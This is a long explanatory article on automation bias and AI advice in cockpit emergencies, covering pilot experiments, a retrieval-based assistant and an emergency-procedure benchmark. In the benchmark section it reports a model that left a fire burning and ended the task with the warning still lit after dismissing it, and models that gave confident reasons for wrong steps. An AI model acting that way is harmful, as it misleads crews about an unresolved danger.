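Thirty of the 32 pilots were first officers, with a median of 2,500 flying hours, and ten had never flown a diversion. Captains, who make the final decision, might rely on the assistant less. The pilots also worked alone, whereas on an airliner a second pilot might have mentioned the traffic, or might have read the same screen and agreed.

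The airline's preferences also make the Hanover result harder to interpret. Pilots who asked learned that their company would prefer Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf, so a pilot who picked Hanover may have been following the airline as much as the tablet. This can't easily explain why the groups differed, since every group could ask. But for pilots with recommendations, the assistant recommended Hanover and not Berlin, so its advice seemed to agree with the airline's preference and may have been more persuasive as a result.

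The "AI" was a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. It added up scores for each criterion and penalised a shortfall more heavily than it rewarded a surplus. They argue that it used so many criteria that pilots found it as opaque as a neural network. It is a reasonable substitute for AI when studying how people respond to advice. But the formula scored only what was in the table, and a learned model may not have such a clear limit. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* compares models trained on professional pilots' choices in an online survey, expanded to 7,140 scenarios. Such a model could have the same gaps as the survey, and pilots would have no table to check for what was missing.

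### Later tests

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with pilots. The NICo simulator trial by González Cabeza and colleagues had no group without the app. DLR's Hawkeye resembles the version with both kinds of support, but it displays its three best airports all the time. In the Munich experiment, pilots with that version saw no recommendation until something went wrong, which gave them a chance to form their own plan first. Results for one design may not hold for the other.

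The closest later test comes from emergency medicine. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked 35 clinicians to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each case lasted about 90 seconds, and the clinicians had another 30 seconds to answer. They worked without AI, with a running summary of the patient's data, or with the summary followed by recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong.

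When clinicians had both the summary and recommendations, their odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone did not clearly improve their decisions, and neither kind of support changed how long they took. These results are more favourable to recommendations than those of the pilot experiment. Clinicians who saw a wrong recommendation switched to a wrong answer in only two of 71 decisions, which also fits the idea that a recommendation does less harm when it comes after the information.

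But the recommendations can't account for all of the benefit. They appeared only at the end of each case, and in about a third of the decisions the clinician gave a final answer before seeing them. Of those early answers, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with the summary alone, although the screens had been the same until then. Among later answers the gap was smaller, 68% against 65%. Some of the benefit may therefore reflect chance or differences between the cases.

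Zhang and Reicherts also made the comparison with large language models in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), in which participants chose investment funds to suit an investor's profile. One assistant recommended funds outright. The other asked participants to write down their own plan and reasons, then gave feedback on them. With the second, participants built slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades, but they found the first a better source of new ideas. They were evenly split on which assistant they preferred. Writing out a plan takes effort, which a pilot with a sick passenger can spare less easily than an investor.

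## Whether pilots notice when the advice is wrong

Most of the Munich pilots who received a recommendation to land at Hanover didn't notice that it didn't account for the other traffic heading there. Researchers have run tests like this on pilots, students and cadets since at least 1994. They give people an aid that is usually right, make it fail at chosen moments, and count how many notice.

### Two errors and their opposite

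Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when a pilot misses a problem because the system missed it. A commission error occurs when a pilot follows wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. The Hanover pilots made both kinds of error to some extent, following a poor recommendation and overlooking the traffic because the table left it out.

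Underreliance, the opposite fault, is rejecting advice that the pilot should have followed. The Tupolev crew over Überlingen did this when they kept descending after TCAS had correctly told them to climb. A pilot who ignores an aid completely never makes a commission error, so that pilot would get a perfect score in a study that counts only those errors.

A better standard is trust calibration, which means matching trust to the system's reliability in the case at hand. A pilot who knows that an app is right nine times in ten still has to judge whether it is right this time.

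Time pressure should make automation bias worse. People making an uncertain decision gather evidence until they think they have enough to act, and a deadline makes them settle for less. A recommendation takes a second or two to read, while the evidence against it may be on another page or with a controller and may take a minute to find. A hurried pilot can therefore act on the recommendation alone. Rejecting advice also takes time, because the pilot then needs another plan.

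This reasoning predicts that hurried people will follow whatever reaches them first, which need not be the machine. At Überlingen it was the controller.

### Pilots who looked and still chose badly

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. All of them could draw routes on a map and have the computer work out the fuel and time. Ten pilots had only these tools. Another ten could also ask the computer to find a route that met limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

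The suggestions helped when a storm had a headwind to its south and a tailwind to its north. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. Three of them never looked at the winds. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions went north.

The flight that tested whether pilots would notice bad advice went from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have merged. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose that route, as did three of those who could ask for a route and four of those who received one automatically.

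This is weak evidence that automatic suggestions caused the poor choices, because each group had only ten pilots. Five pilots in the drawing and automatic groups combined chose the eastern route. If the software version had made no difference, at least four of those five would have been in the automatic group by chance about 15% of the time.

Nine of the ten pilots who received automatic suggestions worked out routes on both sides of the weather in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them then rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, saw no other option, and went back to the computer's eastern route without examining the storms beside it as critically. One pilot said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore don't accept that the pilots simply trusted the computer too much.

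The researchers give a better explanation from an earlier case, in which being given a route by the computer changed which display pilots looked at and what they looked for. The computer's route was reasonable but passed close to a storm. Pilots who drew their own route had to choose it one leg at a time, so they zoomed in, saw how near the storm was and asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who were given the finished route mostly looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

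Pilots who drew a route by hand didn't always find a good one either. One pilot went east around the entire Texas storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

Pilots can also be mistaken about what they checked. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. When the pilots described their decisions, they were likely to recall cues that they expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot's account of having checked is therefore poor evidence that the check took place. This also makes it less reassuring that pilots told Zhang and colleagues they would double-check a diversion tool.

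Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only when they searched the data afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to call themselves accountable. Pilots' associations argue that pilots should have control because they are responsible. This experiment gives little reason to expect that telling pilots they are responsible will make them check.

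### What an aid gains and loses

An aid that people follow too readily may still improve their decisions overall. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that measured both effects. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

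| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed almost two thirds of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. They missed about 40% of the events it failed to flag, while students without the aid missed 3%. Students with the aid still did better overall, because they gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it got right and about six fewer on the events it got wrong.

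The "about 6" in the bottom right of the table is inferred from Skitka's totals, because she doesn't report how the unaided students did on the six events with wrong instructions. She also counted any button press as noticing a silent event, even if it was the wrong button, which makes both groups look better than they were.

The same sum works for any aid:

**expected quality = (how often the advice is right × quality when it is right) + (how often it is wrong × quality when it is wrong)**

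Quality here is the share of good decisions. For the students, it is 0.88 × 94% + 0.12 × 47%, or about 89%. An aid is worth having if people make a larger share of good decisions with it than without it. If the students had reacted the same way to a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping them at a reliability of about 80%.

Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses. A pilot pushes the nose down to recover from a wing stall, but pulls it up and retracts the flaps to recover from a tail stall. In *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 commercial pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches, most of them with ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed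 what to do. The displays were right 70% of the time.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), the group developing the icing system, give the figures for stalls. Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of cases. With accurate information they stalled in 18%, and with inaccurate information in 89%. At 70% reliability, the expected rate is

**0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% ≈ 39%**

So the aid would have increased stalls from 30% to 39% overall. To leave the stall rate unchanged, it would have had to be right about 83% of the time. This assumes that approaches with bad information were otherwise no harder than the rest. Bragg and colleagues don't give separate stall figures for the two displays. However, Sarter and Schroeder report that inaccurate information did more harm on the command display, and in types of icing the pilots didn't know well.

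Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, whose team included Sarter, make an exception for urgent problems such as a stall, where a command may be preferable even if it is sometimes wrong. According to the formula, that exception makes sense when pilots have so little time that they would usually choose badly on their own, because even a fairly unreliable command can then improve on their choices. The pilots in the icing experiment did well enough without help that a 70% reliable aid could not improve on theirs.

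A more reliable aid fails less often, but people may also be less likely to catch its failures. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose people decide well 95% of the time when the advice is right. If an aid is right 90% of the time and people decide well in 60% of its failures, they decide well 91.5% of the time overall. If the aid is instead right 99% of the time and people decide well in only 20% of its failures, the overall rate still rises to about 94%. The developers therefore have a good argument that greater reliability can easily outweigh reduced vigilance, although each remaining failure is more dangerous.

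The formula also weights all bad decisions equally. In the experiment by Layton and colleagues, good advice saved eight minutes and some fuel, while bad advice sent pilots between two severe thunderstorms. An aid that helps ten times and harms once may not be worth having if the harm is that serious. A developer who reports only average accuracy leaves out how serious the errors are.

Skitka tested whether a second pilot catches the failures that the first misses, and found that 48 pairs of students made just as many errors of both kinds as 48 students working alone. The second student in each pair had 75 multiplication problems to solve during the flights, which is a reasonable imitation of a busy copilot's workload. But the students had just met, whereas a trained crew cross-check each other every day.

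### Fast advice and slow advice

None of these experiments isolates the effect of time pressure. Layton's pilots had no deadline, and the Munich pilots were in no hurry when they chose Hanover, so automation bias can occur without time pressure. Pilots did very badly when they got wrong advice about ice and had to act quickly, but that task differed from route planning in so many other ways that it's unclear how much the urgency contributed.

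*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied how soon an AI's advice arrived. Seventeen people, none of them recruited as pilots, wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a dim landscape from a simulated drone. Objects came into view one at a time, and participants had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target". The AI marked each object red or blue to show how it had classified it. In some blocks of trials, the colour appeared immediately and the researchers had programmed it to be right 78% of the time. In others, it appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and was right 90% of the time.

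| | Instant advice | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Programmed reliability | 78% | 90% |
| Expected accuracy overall | 79% | 87% |
| Expected accuracy if both were 78% reliable | 79% | 84% |

The last two rows come from the formula:

**instant advice: 0.78 × 87.1% + 0.22 × 50.2% ≈ 79%**

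**delayed advice: 0.90 × 90.3% + 0.10 × 61.1% ≈ 87%**

**delayed advice at 78%: 0.78 × 90.3% + 0.22 × 61.1% ≈ 84%**

Delayed advice leads by about eight percentage points. The lead falls to about five when both aids are equally reliable, so most of the original lead comes from how people responded to the advice.

The experiment can't establish that the delay produced those five points, because Baker and colleagues changed speed and reliability together. The people who received delayed advice were using an aid that was right 90% of the time. If it had been right only 78% of the time, they would have seen more than twice as many errors. They might then have followed its wrong advice less often, which would widen the lead, or hesitated over its right advice, which would narrow it. Separating the effects of speed and reliability would take at least two more conditions, instant advice at 90% and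 delayed advice at 78%.

As a rough model, we can assume that people copy the AI on some trials and judge for themselves on the rest. The share of trials on which they copy then equals the gap between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice. That share is 37% for instant advice and 29% for delayed advice. The model also puts their unaided accuracy in the instant blocks at about 80%, slightly above the 79% they would achieve with the advice. If so, instant advice didn't improve their accuracy, but Baker and colleagues don't report a condition without AI that could confirm this.

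They argue that the delay gave people time to form their own impression before the AI could influence it. Some people may also have pressed the button before the colour appeared, so the wrong advice couldn't mislead them. Either way, having one's own view first seems to offer some protection. But a result from a one-second delay is weak evidence about diversions, where a pilot might take minutes to form a view and might lose the option of landing at an airport in the meantime.

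Baker and colleagues also describe the experiment's workload inconsistently, saying in one place that they kept it high throughout and in another that the blocks alternated between low and high. If workload did vary, it could account for some of the difference between the two aids.

### Knowing when to trust

Trust based on an aid's average performance isn't enough, because people may follow the aid when it is wrong. Skitka's students underestimated their aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of the wrong ones, even though an accurate gauge on the same screen contradicted them.

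Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task followed more wrong instructions, and this correlation was stronger (0.66). Skitka asked about these views after the flights, so students who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had just done.

The study by Kahn and colleagues gives some reason to think people can learn better calibration. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers analysed the easier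 rounds, in which participants could see every feature they needed.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and experience of AI. The cadets also paid more attention to evidence of reliability. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% of trials against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the public.

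Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and in high-stakes decisions may explain this, though they say they can't prove it. Skill at the task is another possible explanation. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five practice trials are a crude measure of skill. Kahn and colleagues also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Since every participant answered before seeing advice, the study couldn't measure omission errors.

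The study's figures for underreliance are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that cadets were no better at accepting good advice. But the AI was right in only about half the trials, so these figures would mean that people rejected nearly nine out of ten pieces of good advice. The researchers probably counted everyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice, including people whose answer already agreed with it. The study is therefore fair evidence that cadets were less easily misled, but it provides very little evidence about whether they were too sceptical.

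How people should adjust their trust also depends on the kind of mistake an aid makes. Suppose ten of 100 encounters between drones will end in a collision unless someone acts. One aid might warn of all ten but also give five false alarms, while another gives no false alarms but misses five of the ten. Both are right in 95 encounters, but operators should trust them differently. A third of the first aid's warnings are false, but it is always safe to rely on its silence. The second aid's warnings are all real, but the operator has to keep looking when it is silent because it may have missed a collision.

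Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested whether people respond differently to false alarms and misses. Sixty-eight participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to one or the other. They adjusted sensibly, acting on warnings more often when the aid was prone to misses and relying on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms. But their ratings of trust fell by similar amounts with both kinds of error, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in their behavior.

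Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, which is rare in a cockpit. Pilots soon discover when an app has marked a usable runway in red, but if it has overlooked a better airport, they land somewhere acceptable and may never find out.

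## How often the AI's own advice is right

In most of those experiments, the researchers decided in advance how often the aid would be wrong. For an assistant built on a large language model, someone has to measure the error rate, which depends on the model and on the data and documents it is given.

### From a warning light to an answer

LeRAAT, Stanford's assistant for a simulated Airbus A320neo, waits in the background until a master warning or caution comes on or the pilot asks a question. Schlichting and colleagues describe what happens next:

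1. A plug-in copies the flight data and all ECAM messages from the simulator and sends them to a server.
2. The server looks up the runways and weather at nearby airports.
3. It searches the aircraft's manuals and other aviation documents for the ten most relevant passages.
4. It combines all of this into one prompt, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes a short reply.

The search can find relevant passages even when they share no words with the query. Software has already converted the manuals to plain text and cut them into short, overlapping passages. A second model has turned each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things have similar lists. The server converts the query in the same way and picks the ten passages whose lists are closest to the query's list.

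Errors can enter at every step. The flight data may be false, as when the monitoring system on Qantas Flight 32 registered an open generator switch as closed. The data may also be incomplete. Three professional pilots who tried LeRAAT asked for more information about runway directions and for NOTAMs, the official notices of closed runways and broken equipment. Without these notices, the assistant could suggest a closed runway in a reply that looked sound.

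Splitting a manual into passages can separate an instruction from its condition. The Cessna 172S handbook lists the steps for restoring electrical power after a fire under a heading that applies only once the fire is out. A passage that began just below that heading would read as an instruction to switch the power back on. Overlapping the passages makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The search can also return a similar passage that doesn't apply, such as the checklist for a double engine failure at high altitude when the aircraft is at 3,000 feet. Ten passages may also be too few, since Flight 32 produced about 100 checklists by its captain's count.

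In the last step, the model can drop a condition, mix up two procedures or fill a gap with general knowledge. Schlichting and colleagues instruct the model to be concise, which leaves the pilot less to check. They acknowledge that invented statements are hard to identify without a separate way to verify them.

The three pilots flew two scenarios, a fuel imbalance in cruise and a double hydraulic pump failure just before landing. They liked how LeRAAT explained where they could go and why. Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed its instructions resolved the situation faster than those who didn't, but with three pilots, one of those groups had at most one member in each scenario. The researchers report no independent grading of the advice, and the Learjet trial of Stanford's related assistant hasn't yet produced one.

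### Seventy-three emergencies

AeroCopilotBench, a 2026 test, grades language models on their actions during emergency procedures. Its 73 tasks cover two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper Seminole. The captain flies and chooses where to land, while the model reads the instruments and operates the switches and levers. A run succeeds only if the model achieves every goal without breaking a safety rule, such as the one against shutting down the working engine.

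Twelve models attempted each task three times. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs, but its results varied enormously with the type of emergency. These are five of the twelve types:

| Emergency | Aircraft | Successful runs by GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure in flight | Piper | 35 of 36 |
| Engine failure during take-off | Piper | 30 of 33 |
| Engine failure and restart | Cessna | 22 of 30 |
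| Electrical fire | Cessna | 14 of 30 |
| Engine fire in flight | Piper | 1 of 12 |
| All twelve types | both | 159 of 219 |

A pilot who knew only the model's average accuracy would trust its advice too little during an engine failure and far too much during an engine fire.

The model succeeded in all three runs on 39 of the 73 tasks, or 53.4%. The expected share would have been 38% (0.726³) if every task had been equally hard and every run independent, and 72.6% if the model had always done the same thing on the same task. The actual result lies between the two, so failures depended partly on the task and partly on chance. The other 34 tasks had 42 successes in total, with at most two on each, so on at least 21 tasks the model handled an emergency correctly in one run and failed in another.

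Most failed runs, across all the models, achieved the critical goals but left something else undone. To a pilot whose engine is running again, these failures would seem less serious than the headline figure suggests. They are less reassuring when the unfinished task matters later, such as reconnecting a standby battery.

The test's designers examined all 557 failed runs by four models that showed their reasoning. They found that in 54% of these runs the model had, without giving a reason, either skipped a step it carried out in another run of the same type of emergency or undone a correct setting. In 39%, the model gave a reason for departing from the aircraft's handbook.

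In one simulated electrical fire in the Cessna, DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched off the main power but left the standby battery armed, writing that the battery should probably stay armed for normal operation. The armed battery kept the fire burning. The model checked the warning panel five more times, and the fire warning was lit each time, but it concluded that the light might stay on until someone reset it. It then opened the cabin vents, restored the power and ended the task with the warning still lit.

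A pilot may find an AI's mistake harder to catch when the AI gives a reason for it, because the mistake sounds sensible. Three of the four models closed the cowl flap to cut off oxygen to an engine fire. The flap lets cooling air through the engine compartment, and the procedure in the Piper's handbook is to open it. Mistakes with a stated reason also persist as models improve. From the weakest of the four models to the strongest, the number of failed items without a stated reason fell from 526 to 114, while the number with a stated reason stayed between 117 and 164. GPT-5.6-sol, which was not among the four, succeeded in 40% of runs on the 20 tasks where such mistakes were common and in 80% on a comparison set.

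Knowing about aviation was not enough to handle emergencies either. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models answered 1,200 multiple-choice aviation questions about as accurately as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it completed fewer than half as many emergency runs.

These scores don't show how often a product like LeRAAT would be wrong, because the models had no handbook or checklist and had to recall each procedure from memory. Giving them the right page should help most where general knowledge conflicts with the aircraft's handbook, and perhaps less where a model leaves out a step that it can evidently recall. None of the tasks involved choosing an airport. The test also compares models with one another, so there is no pilot's score to compare with the 72.6%.

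Developers have since released stronger models, but no scores for them on this test seem to have appeared as of early December 2026. They may do much better on skipped steps, but the engine-fire result is a reason to check each type of emergency separately.

### Risks that pilots refuse

An AI assistant can describe the procedure correctly and still recommend a risk that a pilot wouldn't take. In a 2025 conference paper, *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, De Morais, Giollo and colleagues gave six hypothetical dilemmas to 36 professional pilots, 36 people with no flying experience and one language model.

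| Share choosing the riskier option | Pilots | Lay people | Model (one system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the weather radar | 0% | 22% | risky |
| Proceed despite the risk of a serious failure | 0% | 31% | risky |
| Continue through a storm | 0% | 47% | risky |
| Go back for more survivors | 0% | 18% | risky |
| Gamble instead of accepting certain deaths | 100% | 65% | risky |
| Gamble instead of saving some people for certain | 43% | 47% | safe |

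In the rescue dilemma, a crew has 20 survivors on board and can go back for 30 more, with a 50% chance of losing everyone. Returning home saves 20 people. Going back saves an average of 25, because half the time all 50 survive. The model chose to go back, and every pilot chose to return home. All the pilots gambled when the alternative was certain deaths, however, so they weren't simply averse to risk. They seem to have treated the three flying hazards as unacceptable whatever the possible benefit.

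De Morais and colleagues tested only one model, which is too few to support their conclusion that AI lacks the safety culture pilots absorb through training. They used Phi-3-Mini, a small model with about three billion parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia, aviation texts and accident reports. A different model, or the same one with a reworded question, might have answered differently.

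The statistics don't support the claim. The paper reports a significant difference between the pilots and the model on the flying questions, with an adjusted p-value below 0.005, although it also says it does no such testing on a single system. If 36 pilots choose the safe option and one model chooses the risky one, the probability that the only risky answer would be the model's by chance is 1 in 37, or 0.027, so no correct test on one answer could produce a p-value as low as 0.005.

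The study is more useful as a design for a better one, which would ask many current models the same questions many times. The answers would show whether the models treat a thunderstorm as a strict limit or as a risk to weigh against a shorter flight.

### Plans in seconds

The US Air Force has counted how many machine-made plans were usable. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH, each about two weeks long, in which software teams built tools for air battle managers, who assign aircraft and weapons to tasks.

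| Experiment | What the tools produced | Reported gain in speed | Usable machine output | Usable human output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | possible actions | 7 times | no rate given; errors on a par with people's | no rate given |
| DASH 2, July | weapons matched to targets | 16 to 400 times, depending on the account | about 70% for one tool | no rate given |
| DASH 3, September | complete courses of action | up to 90% less time | 97% for the best tool | 48% |

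In the first experiment, battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, the Air Force's own account, that they produced three times as many valid solutions with the software. Because the software always came second, practice may explain part of the gain.

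Official and press accounts of the second experiment differ. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says the software was about as accurate as people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, who said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds but that they weren't necessarily all viable. The errors were subtle, such as not considering which sensor suits the weather. Both accounts can be true if people's plans were often unworkable too.

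The reported differences in speed don't match either. Claude said that people needed about 16 minutes for three plans, which Breaking Defense converts into a 400-fold difference per plan. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, puts the difference at 16-fold. The two figures may measure different things.

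Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of every 300 would be faulty. A person spending 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours to check all 300. In practice, battle managers look at the top of a ranked list, so they need to know how often the first few suggestions are sound, but none of the accounts includes that figure.

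*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third experiment, the tools generated plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. One participant described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained much of the gap between the AI tools and the human planners. The organisers had deliberately taken the battle managers outside their normal training, giving them about 20 pages of new material to absorb and unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software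 could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The 97% is also the result of the best of seven teams, while the 48% is for people in general. The 97% measures the plans the software generated, not the decisions people made with them. The simulation did not fully include weather, which often decides a diversion, and staff introduced its effects by hand.

Later accounts add little about quality. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that a follow-up in May 2026 again sped up decisions and that the analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further DASH experiment but gives no accuracy figure.

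DASH is good evidence that software can beat people at an unfamiliar planning task when someone has prepared its data well. Choosing an alternate airport is closer to what an airline crew has trained for, and nobody prepares the data for the software beforehand.

### What advice has to beat

In a hypothetical example, suppose crews decide well 97% of the time when the AI's advice is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. If they decide well 90% of the time without advice, the advice must be right more than 85% of the time to improve their decisions. If they decide well only 60% of the time without advice, advice that is right 22% of the time is enough.

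The DASH battle managers were easy to help because fewer than half of their plans were usable. The Munich pilots had less need of help, at least after the engine failure, when nearly all of them chose the same sensible airport with or without AI. An assistant can help most in emergencies that crews handle badly, but these are often the rare and confusing ones where its own reliability is hardest to establish.

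Average accuracy also leaves out how the failures are distributed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering the principle that a system should behave the same way each time under the same conditions. They run each task several times and calculate

**consistency = (2p − 1)²**

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, then average the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

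Suppose two assistants are each right 90% of the time across ten equally common types of emergency. One always fails on engine fires and only on engine fires, so its consistency is 1. The other fails one time in ten on every type, so its consistency is 0.64. An airline can tell its pilots not to use the first assistant for engine fires, and the assistant's advice will then be right whenever they use it. Limiting the second assistant to certain types of emergency would not make it safe, because it fails equally often on all of them. But a system that failed every time would also have a consistency of 1, so consistency is useful only if the system is also accurate.

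In AeroCopilotBench, Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash both succeeded in about 59% of runs, but Qwen was more consistent. It succeeded in all three runs on 37 tasks, compared with 31 for Gemini. When Qwen failed to meet a particular requirement, it failed the same one in another run 88% of the time, compared with 56% for Gemini, so a tester could map Qwen's weak points more easily.

Erratic failures are easier to expose by asking again. When GPT-5.6-sol omitted a step, 88% of the time it carried out that step in at least one of its other two attempts at the same task. Repeating the question would help much less with a mistaken belief, such as the one about the cowl flap, because the model may repeat it with the same confident explanation.

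Inconsistency also undermines what pilots learn in training. If an assistant handles a certain type of fire correctly 80% of the time, four in five pilots will see it succeed on their first try, and about half will see it succeed on all of their first three. They would have good reason to trust it, but would still get bad advice in one out of five such fires.

Greater accuracy won't necessarily make newer models more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They also cite the FAA's target of no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Advice that a pilot can reject doesn't have to meet that standard, but tests of this size provide little evidence about rare failures. Even a model that succeeded in all 219 runs of AeroCopilotBench could fail in up to about 1.4% of similar emergencies,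 at the usual 95% confidence level.

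## Whether design, training and rules can keep the speed and protect quality

Because tests can't rule out rare failures, even a good assistant will sometimes give crews bad advice. Designers have several ideas for helping pilots catch it, but most of them use up some of the time the software saves. Researchers have measured how people feel about these remedies more often than whether pilots make better decisions with them.

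### Showing how sure the system is

Software can estimate how likely its advice is to be right and display that estimate, called a confidence score, beside the advice. The pilot can then quickly follow advice with a high score and check only the rest.

Suppose an assistant is right in 90 of 100 emergencies, but unevenly: 98% of the time in 80 of them and 58% of the time in the other 20. A crew who know only the average can't tell the two groups apart. If a score marks the 20 doubtful cases, and the crew decide those alone and get 75% of them right, the overall rate rises from 90% to

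**0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 75% ≈ 93%**

But emergencies that are hard for the software may be hard for people too. If the crew get only half of the doubtful cases right, the overall rate falls to about 88%, and they would have done better following the weak advice. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. People can do worse with a weak aid than they would alone if they trust it too much, and they do worse than a strong aid would alone if they trust it too little.

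In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continuously updated display of its confidence. The pilots with the updated display stalled significantly less often. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, as a pilot must after mistaking tail ice for wing ice.

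McGuirl and Sarter's study is better evidence than researchers have for any other remedy here, because it measured what happened to the aircraft as well as what the pilots thought of the aid. But the study is twenty years old, and icing suits its method because the pilot has few responses to choose from and the aircraft's behaviour soon shows whether the response was right. When a crew is flying towards the second-best airport, nothing in the aircraft's behaviour shows that another airport would have been better.

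A score also has to be calibrated, meaning about 80% of the advice marked "80%" turns out to be right. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether calibration changes what people do. They asked 150 online workers to say whether they would cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast, and 175 others to approve or refuse loans. For the rain forecasts, calibration cut the average gap between the stated and actual chance from about nine percentage points to less than one. Yet people did not trust the calibrated forecasts more than the originals or follow them more closely.

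When Nizri and colleagues adjusted calibrated scores to correct for a known bias, people's decisions followed the calibrated scores more closely. People tend to treat a stated 90% as if it were about 80%, so the adjusted display shows roughly 90% when the real chance is 80%. This would be a poor choice for a cockpit, because following advice more closely helps only when the advice is good, and a pilot who learned that the numbers were inflated would have reason to doubt all of them.

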